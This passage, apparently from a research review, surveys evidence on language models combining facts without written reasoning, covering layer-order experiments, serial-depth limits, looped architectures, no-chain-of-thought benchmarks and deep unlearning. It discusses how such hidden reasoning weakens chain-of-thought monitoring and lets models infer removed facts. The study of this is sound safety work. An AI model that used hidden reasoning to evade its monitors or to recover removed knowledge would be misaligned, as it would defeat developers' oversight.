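| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62 |

The order fits the account, but Patchscopes detected the bridge at the end of the first hop in only 46 to 75 percent of correct answers, and its presence there doesn't prove that the model used it. For causal evidence, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the last word to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They report signs of information passing between the two positions in 78 to 97 percent of correct answers, but that figure includes cases in which they could only read the information, so it mixes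 causal and correlational evidence.

The repair experiment, called back-patching, copied the state at the last word from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue. This often produced the right answer, which is causal evidence that the network had the knowledge it needed but couldn't use it in the normal order. The success rates are generous, though, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, so some of the repairs may have been luck.

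Biran and colleagues suggest that models often fail because they find the bridge too late. In failures, the bridge appeared later on average in four of the six models, including three layers later in Llama 3 8B, and slightly earlier in the other two. Llama 3 70B found the bridge around layer 29 on questions it got wrong, which left about 50 layers for the second lookup, so it probably didn't run out of layers. It seems more likely that those layers couldn't supply the second fact. Back-patching can't distinguish these explanations, because moving a state to an earlier layer gives the model both more layers and access to facts in earlier ones.

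### Why a network may need two copies of a fact

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports clearer evidence of missing copies in a small eight-layer network trained from scratch. The researchers made up 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the network on all 40,000 facts individually. They also trained it on many two-hop examples, but built these from only 95 percent of the facts, so the other 5 percent never appeared in combination.

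After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered its training examples almost perfectly but answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions about the 95 percent correctly. When the researchers trained it for about 50 times as long, its accuracy on those questions approached 100 percent, a delayed jump known as grokking. Its accuracy on questions about the other 5 percent had not improved after 2 million steps.

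To see why, Wang and colleagues ran each question twice, changing one part, such as the starting entity, the second time. They then copied one internal state at a time from the altered run into the original and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the network identified the bridge by layer 5 and used later layers to look up the second fact. Before the long extra training, it had probably only memorised the two-hop answers.

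For the 5 percent, layer 5 still held the right bridge and the right second relation, but the later layers didn't contain the fact to look up. Training had never required those facts as a second step, so it hadn't led the network to store another copy of them in the later layers. This would explain why models needed practice with a fact as the second step in the experiments of Zhang and Karmim and their colleagues. But the order of storage may not be the whole problem, since Balesni and colleagues tried to get Llama 3 8B to store their invented facts in the right order and it still failed to combine them.

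#### Comparing facts instead of chaining them

The difficulty is specific to chains of facts. When Wang and colleagues trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age, it succeeded even with facts it had only seen on their own. The network doesn't need one age to find the other, so it can look up both in the same early layers and compare them later. It therefore needs to store only one copy of each fact.

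They also tested a harder version that unusually closely resembles data filtering. They left some entities' ages and other attributes out of the training data, but kept some comparisons with entities whose attributes the network did learn. For example, the data might omit Ann's age but include that she is older than Bob and younger than Carl. After long training, the network correctly compared two entities with missing attributes 99.3 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for guessing. When the researchers examined its internal states, they found that it had inferred most of the missing values.

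This is a clear case of recomposition during training. The limit on sequential steps in a single pass didn't prevent it, because the network could refine its estimates over very many training steps. But, as in the city experiment, the data was ideal. Each entity in a test question was connected to more than 50 facts on average, and the network trained far longer than it needed to memorise the facts.

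### When the answer appears before the bridge

The evidence that models resolve hops in order comes mostly from two-hop questions, and longer chains look less orderly. *Layer-Order Inversion* used Patchscopes to study questions of up to four hops in GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B. With two hops, the bridge became readable before the answer. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last word around layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge, which became readable at the subject's name around layer 5.6. This couldn't happen if the network had to finish each hop before starting the next.

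The proposed explanation is that the wording of a question activates possible answers before the network has worked through the chain. For example, a question that asks for an official language makes English and French plausible whatever the country is. The early layers retrieve many possible answers at once, and attention in the later layers selects the one that fits.

The researchers also tested for causation by adding noise to the subject's name, copying the disturbed states into a normal run one at a time, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question lowered that probability more than disturbing them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, disturbing the end of the question lowered it much less than disturbing the subject. So the early guesses seem to influence answers mainly when a model is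 bad at following the chain.

An answer that becomes readable at layer 4 may therefore be a good guess rather than the result of four completed lookups. The researchers checked that the models knew every fact in each chain, but they didn't screen out shortcuts as strictly as the SOCRATES test does. Their results are good evidence against a strict order of hops, but they don't show that a model can fit a long chain of reasoning into a few layers. The researchers also lacked the resources to test larger models.

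### Intermediate concepts in newer models

For newer models, the main evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that a small part of a model's internal activity holds concepts the model can report and reason with, and that most of its processing happens elsewhere. They compare this to the "global workspace" theory of human consciousness, but their claim about reasoning doesn't depend on whether a model is conscious.

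The summary *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool built to find these concepts. It measures how each internal activation affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. Older methods, such as the one Yang and colleagues used on "Superstition", only convert an activation into the words it most resembles. The new lens should therefore be better at finding concepts that influence the output.

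The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that these reportable concepts appear in a band of intermediate layers. A bridge entity would be most useful there, because the network has had enough layers to compute it and still has layers left to use it.

But the lens measures average effects. If it shows "John Lennon" in the middle of a two-hop question, the name usually affects the output but may have played no part in this particular answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the answer changes to match.

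*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studied how a model that reads both images and text combines facts. The researchers showed it a national flag and asked for a fact about the country's capital, so the model had to identify the country, then the capital, then the fact. In 40 such cases, they found that changing the model's internal representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and that changing its representation of the capital as well gave them better control. They excluded the words of the final answer from the components they changed, so they weren't simply inserting the answer.

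This is direct evidence that a model can use an intermediate concept it never writes down. But the test is small, and countries and capitals are among the easiest intermediate concepts. The same result with an obscure technical concept would matter more for capability removal.

Measurements without such changes can't establish as much. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that tests of recall and tests of reasoning produce different patterns of activity across a network's layers. They make no causal claim about these patterns.

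### How much computation fits into one pass

Even if every layer had access to every fact, a single pass could do only a limited number of steps in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure this limit. They break a network's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of these operations that runs from one piece of readable text to the next.

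Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. To add four numbers, a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results, which takes two steps. Adding 4,096 numbers this way takes only 12 steps. Making each layer much wider therefore adds few steps, but each new layer adds all the steps needed to compute it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated upper limits on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models. The limit was 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high.

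Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Take a model with 40 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, for a total of 3,280. Doubling the width raises this to 3,440, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 6,560. (These figures aren't comparable with the Gemma ones, because the two groups count basic operations differently.)

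A depth of 3,280 steps is an upper limit on a model's sequential reasoning. The number of hops a real model can manage may be far lower, because a single lookup seems to take several layers, each with dozens of these steps, and the measure doesn't indicate how well a model uses them.

The limit on how many steps a model can do in one pass has risen slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that open-weight models have barely become deeper in recent years, apart from a few with unusual designs. Developers have mostly lengthened models' reasoning by training them to write more of it out. If that continues, a stronger model would know more and use each pass better, but couldn't do many more steps without writing.

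The measure also depends on what people count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a model that drafts a whole passage and revises it over several rounds. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, the model's depth is only about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they don't, its depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, up to 48.

### Models that reuse their layers

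A looped, or recurrent-depth, model runs its internal states through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which gives it more sequential steps. It also doesn't need a second copy of each fact in later layers, because a bridge entity found on one loop can go back through the early layers on the next.

Wang and colleagues suspected that reusing layers would help with the 5 percent of facts that their network couldn't combine, and a version that shared parameters between layers did somewhat better. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tested the idea on the same kind of task with a four-layer network that could run its layers up to eight times. Reusing the layers was enough for the network to combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training.

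In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary looping still works imperfectly. After the first loop, they could often read the right bridge almost perfectly, but the network represented it quite differently from the same name in the input. When they corrected this mismatch without further training, the network combined new facts almost as well as familiar ones. Shi had similar success by replacing the internal state at the bridge after fine-tuning. Both results are causal and show that a model can hold the right intermediate answer in a form that its next lookup can't use.

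Fu and colleagues' design, which passes on both the internal state and the bridge's ordinary token representation, reached near-perfect accuracy on artificial multi-hop tasks. It also did better than other looped models when trained on real text, so looping may be practical for general language models too.

OpenAI may already use something similar. In September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (cited in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Raschka (2026) treats the design details as rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

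OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They estimate that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

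A model designed to feed its internal states back into itself, instead of writing a chain of thought, could do much more hidden reasoning. Each step adds the depth of a full pass, so after 1,000 steps the model would have about 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass. It could then infer a removed fact through many intermediate steps without writing down anything for a developer to inspect.

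### Which limits would remain in a stronger model

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, overcame the problem of the missing second copies without changing the ordinary transformer's design, although Wang and colleagues had blamed its lack of recurrence. They trained a similar eight-layer network on a smaller version of the same task, and showed it each individual fact a second time with a placeholder token, which moved the fact into the position it would occupy as the second hop of a question. The network never saw the test facts in combination, but it eventually learned to combine them without error.

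Besides the extra format, the network needed two-hop examples made from other facts, and those facts had to appear in the new format too. When only some of the test facts appeared in the new format, the network combined facts only partially. The two-hop task was artificial, and ordinary text doesn't contain placeholders. But it does refer to the same facts in many ways, so a model could get similar practice without anyone arranging it.

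A standard transformer has two limits, regardless of its training. It can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it writes a token, and within a pass it can't send the intermediate answer that links the two facts back to an earlier layer. Better training can work around the second limit by putting facts where later layers can reach them. It can also make each lookup use fewer layers, but it can't remove the limit on how many lookups the model can do in sequence in one pass.

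Two hops are probably well below that ceiling for any large model, since an eight-layer network learned to do them almost perfectly. Much deeper models therefore seem to fail two-hop questions mainly because of their training, and a stronger model of the same design could overcome this. The architectural limit should matter more when inferring a removed fact takes a long chain of dependent steps, but researchers haven't established how long that chain would have to be for a frontier model.

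## How hidden composition changes with model size, training data and newer models

The best scores on SOCRATES came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which their developers have since replaced several times. If newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out the steps, a developer who reads only the chain of thought will miss more recomposition with each generation. Later experiments suggest that this ability is growing quickly in the largest models, although small models trained from scratch hardly show it.

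### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with showing that recent frontier models answer multi-hop questions better when meaningless extra tokens follow them. The test he published in January 2026 also gives the clearest comparison between older and newer models.

He started with questions whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which a famous person died. He then used the number to look up something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a certain Nobel Prize or Oscar in the year 1900 plus that number. A third hop could lead from the state to its motto, or from the winner to the day of the month they were born. That day is also a number, so it could start another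 lookup and make a four-hop question.

The facts in these chains are largely unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have read them together. He left out steps so familiar that they hardly count as lookups, such as getting from "the 17th US president" to Andrew Johnson. Each type of question also had enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. He relied on question design rather than a search of training text like the one behind SOCRATES, so a few shortcuts may remain.

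Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the single lookups right, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. So when it got a full question wrong without written reasoning, the cause was almost always a failure to combine facts it could recall individually.

| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

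Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. On three hops, GPT-4 scored no better than chance and Opus 4 only slightly better, so Gemini 3 Pro is the only one of the three that clearly beat chance.

Some of these questions closely resemble the year questions in SOCRATES, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7 percent. Gemini's 60 percent isn't directly comparable, because its prompt included 20 example questions and a string of extra tokens, but the gap is so large that much of it is probably real improvement. The gap also makes it riskier to assume that newer models will fail on questions with an awkward bridge, such as a year, because older models did.

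There is some doubt about Gemini's scores because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt had to write the start of the model's reply himself and mark any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. If the service he used sometimes hid the reasoning from him, the scores would be too high, but he put the chance of a large overestimate at a bit under 10 percent. He had capped replies at 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning, and raising the cap hardly changed the results. Gemini also failed on four-hop questions, which should have been easy with hidden reasoning.

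Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, which is cheaper to use. One possible explanation is that Opus 4 is larger and size matters more here than recent training, but Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes.

### Extra tokens with no content

Opus 4 and Gemini scored best when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Adding the numbers raised Gemini's score from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Opus 4's score rose from 17 to 31 percent on two hops and from 5 to 7 percent on three. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

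The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the network processes every token in the prompt, so adding them lets it do more computation on the question before it replies. The model can use the extra tokens to do more computation in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of steps that depend on one another, because information still can't move back to an earlier layer.

Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion parameters). The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with extra tokens.

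| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Name the last letter of a state's capital | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Rows of dots worked about as well as counting, while scrambled sequences helped less. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition, so size alone doesn't guarantee the effect. In earlier research that Brauer and colleagues cite, replacing a model's chain of thought with dots didn't help, so newer models seem to have developed this ability without anyone training them for it.

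The researchers could also see some of the hidden work in the internal states. In the two-fact sums, the first fact became readable over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the total just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, the two facts were still readable but the total was not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. To test whether these states affected the answer, they copied the states at the dots from one question into another that was identical except for the fact it used. The model then gave the first question's answer 13 percent of the time, and even when it didn't, that answer became much more likely.

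Using another language model to interpret the readings, they recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases. This suggests that a developer who runs the model on its own servers could look for recomposition outside the written text. But each intermediate value was a single number or name, and the pieces of a removed technical subject might be much harder to recognise.

### Why four hops are harder than the trend predicts

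Gemini scored 60 percent at two hops, 34 percent at three and near chance at four. The four-hop score doesn't fit a pattern in which each extra hop multiplies the chance of success by the same amount. That multiplier would be 34 ÷ 60, or about 0.57, giving a four-hop score of about 0.57 × 34, or 19 percent.

This calculation works only for Gemini. Opus 4's scores predict less than 2 percent at four hops, which is too low to distinguish from guessing. Gemini's prediction depends on the extra tokens. Without them, Gemini scores 46 and 18 percent, which predicts only about 7 percent at four hops.

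One explanation is that a long chain uses up the network's layers, so success falls faster with each hop. Another is that the four-hop questions are harder in other ways. Several of the three-hop questions that Gemini got right end with an award winner's date of birth. A four-hop question often continues from that date, using the day of the month to find a state or an element. Many texts give famous actors' birthdays, but hardly any use one to look up a state, so a model gets little training on that step. Because the hop counts and the question types changed together, we can't tell from the scores which mattered more.

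The hard part seems to be recalling a fact that depends on one the model has only just found. When the prompt repeated the problem and included tables with every fact needed, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions and over 75 percent of the four-hop ones. It could follow four links in a row without writing out the steps when it could read the facts instead of recalling them.

The other result comes from addition questions. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao suggested a test for future models: adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 86 and 89 percent respectively. But when the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7 and 36 percent. A network can look up both numbers at the same time,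 but it has to add them before it can look up the element.

### GPT-6 Astra

These scores were already out of date by September 2026, when Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote 24 questions, told the models to answer with their first token, and ran each question at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. Astra never did worse than Sol, and Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops, some through fairly rare facts, compared with two or three for Sol.

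One of his questions starts with the city where Albert Einstein was born, then moves to the longest river through it, the capital city farthest downstream on that river, the inventor that capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. He also asked shorter versions that named the city, the river or the capital.

| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
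|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| The city | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| The river | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| The capital | 3 | 100 | 30 |

Astra's accuracy doesn't fall by a constant proportion here either. Adding the city barely lowers it, but adding Einstein lowers it by two-thirds, even though his birthplace is well known.

The question has weaknesses as a test. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could guess the inventor without following the river downstream. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven plausible elements, so 4 correct answers out of 20 on the longest version could be luck. But Sol could have guessed in the same ways and almost always failed on the longer versions, so Astra was probably doing something that Sol couldn't. Subramani says that the study wasn't systematic.

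*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares Astra with GPT-5.5 more broadly, on 37 sets of tasks. On n-hop lookup, GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent, while Astra made no mistakes even with ten hops. The post doesn't describe this task as recalling stored facts, so it may be closer to what Opus 4.5 did with tables in its prompt than to recomposition. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.5 on other tasks that need several steps in sequence, but it solved only 24 percent of crossword clues and 31 percent of sudoku puzzles.

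The post combines these results into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour for Astra, although the same group had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. However, Astra did so well on the easier tasks that the researchers had to add ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assume that it would fail all of them. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, so it is stronger evidence that hidden reasoning has improved faster than expected than it is for any particular time horizon.

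Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement comes from Astra's design. Subramani suspects that reusing layers, as Astra reportedly does, helps far more than the modest increase in depth would suggest. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable (Fortune, 2026). Raschka says that a larger model that doesn't reuse layers would also do more of its work internally. If he is right, hidden composition would keep improving as models grow, even if every developer stopped reusing layers.

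The results for Gemini and Astra considerably weaken one reason to trust chain-of-thought monitoring, at least for facts that models know well. Balesni and colleagues had noted that if models were fundamentally unable to combine two facts silently, they would probably need written reasoning for many complicated tasks too, which monitors could read.

### Almost nothing at 8 billion parameters

Experiments with smaller models give a very different impression. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of good-quality web text. Some were transformers and others used newer designs. He then gave them a two-hop question that he calls arguably the simplest possible.

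The prompt gives three people's birth years. It then matches each of three more people with someone from the first group born in the same year. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone from the second group. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

When the prompt stated the year directly, all the models scored at least 99 percent. With one extra hop, every model scored within five points of guessing except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50 percent. Guessing is right about a third of the time, so if those transformers guessed whenever they failed to connect the two statements, they connected them only about a quarter of the time. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text in with the statements. He got much the same result with other wordings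 and other facts, such as cities and colleges.

The models could read all the facts in the prompt, so this doesn't directly test recall. But reading a fact should be easier than recalling it, as it was for Opus 4.5, so a model that fails here is unlikely to do well from memory.

These results don't contradict those for Gemini or Astra. The skill appeared only in the largest transformers Allen-Zhu trained, and he thinks bigger ones may well learn it. More training text may also help. Llama 3 8B is the same size as his largest models, but Meta trained it on roughly 15 times as many tokens. In the experiment about programming languages, it had some success combining an invented fact with a real one. The two tests are too different to show that the extra text was the reason.

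Allen-Zhu tested his models straight after pretraining, before the further training that companies give their products. He argues that this later training mostly improves skills a model already has, and recommends including simple multi-hop examples in the pretraining text from an early stage. Developers have good reason to do this because it should make their models more capable in general, but it would also give the models practice at the reasoning that recomposition requires.

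The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were smaller than the transformers in which latent two-hop reasoning was just beginning to appear, and were trained on about half as much text. They would therefore probably have failed to infer the missing biology in a forward pass, even if the remaining text had clearly implied it.

### How much practice each extra hop needs

At least two features of the training data affect hidden composition: how many combined examples a model is trained on, and whether those examples involve the facts it will later need.

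Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured the first effect with a small GPT-2-type network. The larger of their two datasets had 500 invented people and 20 kinds of relation, such as instructor or teacher. They trained the network on every individual fact and some of the possible multi-hop questions, then tested it on questions they had held back. They tried several amounts of training data and counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 80 percent.

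| Hops | Training questions that were enough | Share of all possible questions (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25 | 94.6 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5 | 100 |

In the smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, three hops required 5 times as many questions as two, and four hops required 20 times as many. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. These multiples are rough because they tested only a few amounts of data and didn't look for the smallest amount that would work for two hops.

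The amount of training data needed seems to depend on the number of ways to combine relations rather than the length of the chain of facts. With 20 relations there are 400 possible two-hop combinations, 8,000 with three hops and 160,000 with four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, four-hop questions had just 400 combinations, and the network learned them from the original 20,000 examples. Training on easier questions before harder ones also reduced the data needed, though the amount still grew with each hop.

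Progress was also sudden, with the network scoring 6.3 percent when trained on a million four-hop questions and 100 percent when trained on two million. If large models learn in the same way, a developer could find almost no hidden composition in one generation and a great deal in the next. But large models train on messy text that covers many kinds of question, so their progress may well be smoother, as it was between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions.

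Yao and colleagues tested the network on new combinations, but its training data already included many other questions about the same people. The networks that Karmim and colleagues trained answered only about 1 percent of two-hop questions correctly when the person never appeared in a combined example, and increasing their size from 124 million parameters to 354 or 774 million didn't help.

Two-hop accuracy depended heavily on which of nine formats the extra training text used, even for people who appeared in that text. Sentences that named the bridge entity, as in "her closest friend is Thierry, who was born in May", left accuracy at 2 percent. Sentences that skipped the name and gave only the friend's birthday raised it to 54 percent, and a mixture of formats scored best. It seems that a network learns to skip a step by reading text that skips it, and that text clearly explaining every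 step isn't enough.

Karmim and colleagues argue that no number of parameters can make up for missing exposure. But their largest network had only about a thousandth as many parameters as DeepSeek V3. Very large models answer questions that almost nobody can have written down, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which a certain composer died.

Both could be true if the model needs practice with the second fact, as Zhang and colleagues found, but not with that particular pair. People often refer to elements by number and to prizewinners by year and then say something else about them.

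### Famous people and rare technical facts

Most of the recent evidence for hidden composition involves chemical elements, US states, Nobel laureates and film stars, which appear in training data thousands of times in many different phrasings. The knowledge that developers want to remove, and much of the knowledge that supports it, appears in far fewer documents.

Opus 4 scored 52 percent on two-hop questions limited to the best-known kinds of fact, up from 31 percent on the original set. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell slightly, from 60 to 53 percent, perhaps because it knew the award winners in the original set unusually well. So a stronger model may simply find more facts familiar. If so, a supporting fact that today's model can't use in a chain may be easy for a later model to use.

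We can't learn much about rarity from Allen-Zhu's results, because his test used made-up combinations of names and years that the models read in the prompt. The results do suggest that a small model won't reliably combine even plainly stated facts, which matters for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

The experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Karmim and colleagues imply that rare facts are harder for a model to combine silently, for two reasons. The model may not recall them at all, and it will seldom have read text that uses them as a step towards something else. Technical articles often spell out each step of an argument, and models did not learn silent composition from that kind of writing in Karmim and colleagues' experiment.

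But technical facts may also have an advantage. The test questions deliberately join unrelated things, such as a composer's age and an element, whereas facts within one subject are usually closely related and often appear in the same textbook. Experts also tend to ask the same few kinds of question about everything in their field, such as what something is made of or what it reacts with. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a network needs much less training when there are few combinations.

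None of these experiments varied how common the technical facts were, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger. Researchers could vary this safely with a subject such as mineralogy or old railway equipment. Using a model whose training data is public, they could count how often each fact appears in the data and how often it appears as a step towards another fact, then test which pairs the model can combine without writing out the intermediate step.

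## Do unlearned facts still follow from the facts that remain?

A model's ability to combine facts without writing out the steps matters for removal only if the model still has the right facts to combine. Unlearning usually has a narrower target than data filtering, and experiments since 2024 suggest that it often leaves many of the facts from which the deleted ones follow. They also suggest that removing those remaining facts erases a lot of harmless knowledge. The experiments show much less clearly whether models actually infer the deleted facts.

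### When a fact counts as deeply unlearned

Wu and colleagues, who devised the example of Camila and Wyatt, define deep unlearning in terms of sets of facts. Let K be the facts a model knows before unlearning, U the facts it loses, and R a list of rules, such as that a husband's child is also his wife's. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K and everything that follows from them by applying the rules as many times as needed. A method deeply unlearns a target fact k if

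k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial if the model has lost the target fact but the facts it still knows imply it.

Suppose a model knows ten facts. One, the target, is that Camila's child is Wyatt. Two others together imply it, that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. So do another two, that Wyatt's sister is Zoe and that Zoe's mother is Camila. The remaining five are people's jobs and birthplaces.

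To deeply unlearn the target, the model has to lose the target itself, one of the facts about Xavier and one of the facts about Zoe. There are four ways to choose the two facts about Xavier and Zoe, so there are four minimal deep unlearning sets of three facts each. A set is minimal if leaving out any of its facts would leave a route to the target open.

Wu and colleagues score a method with two measures. For each minimal set U*, they work out what share of it the model has lost, and they use the set with the highest share:

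recall = |U ∩ U*| ÷ |U*|

accuracy = |(K ∖ U*) ∖ U| ÷ |K ∖ U*|

Recall measures what share of the facts that had to be removed are gone, and accuracy measures what share of the other facts the model still knows. Suppose the model loses the target fact, Camila's marriage, and Camila's birthplace. The first two are among the three facts in the closest minimal set, so recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 percent. The birthplace is one of the seven facts outside that set, and the model still knows the other six, so accuracy is 6 ÷ 7, or 86 percent. A method that removed all ten facts would score 100 percent on recall and zero on accuracy.

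If recall is below 100 percent, the target still follows from the facts that remain, because a single remaining route is enough to deduce it. In the example, anyone can still connect Camila to Wyatt through Zoe. The 80 percent recall that Wu and colleagues use as their benchmark is therefore a lenient standard.

### Removing one fact from an invented family

For their experiment, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. They considered using real facts but found existing databases too incomplete; a database might, for instance, list one country as a neighbour of another but not the reverse.

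They fine-tuned four models on the invented facts and then had each model unlearn 55 family relationships, one at a time. Some of these relationships could be deduced from other facts in so many ways that deep unlearning required removing more than ten facts.

The researchers compared four unlearning methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), task vectors, and Who's Harry Potter. NPO makes the unwanted text less likely than it was in the original model but limits how far the model can drift. The task vector method trains a copy of the model intensively on the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy to adjust the original model's next-word probabilities without changing its weights.

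Each of the four methods has a setting that makes the unlearning stronger or weaker. The table shows accuracy, in percent, once the setting was strong enough for recall to reach 80 percent.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 66 | 53 | 56 | 13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 62 | 41 | 56 | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 69 | 64 | 7 |
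| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 74 | 63 | 19 |

Removing a single relationship made even the best combination lose 23 percent of the facts it should have kept. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss, so most of the damage came from continuing to unlearn until the supporting facts were gone too.

The damage was also concentrated near the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relationships. If technical subjects behave the same way, deeply unlearning a dangerous detail would probably also remove much of the harmless science around it.

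The two larger models generally did better. Wu and colleagues think this may be because those models better grasp how facts are connected. That would count against the view that removal gets harder as models improve. But the models came from different developers and were trained on different text, so size may not be the reason.

In this study, a computer program worked out what followed from the remaining facts; the models weren't asked to. The measures therefore describe what someone could deduce after extracting the supporting facts from the model. Such deduction is a sensible worry for a family secret, but it is less clear how much it matters for dual-use science, where users can often find the supporting facts in textbooks.

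### Real facts and a stronger reasoner

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses real facts instead of invented families, so the connections are looser. In the opening example, a model forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Those two facts make it likely that Mount Fuji is a volcano but don't strictly prove it.

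The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each unlearn 200 facts from a large public database. For each unlearned fact, they asked the model about related facts up to three hops away and kept those it was reasonably confident of. OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, then rated from 0 to 5 how well these related facts supported the unlearned one. The effectiveness score is the average proportion by which this rating fell after unlearning, so a score of 1 means nothing remained from which to infer the unlearned fact.

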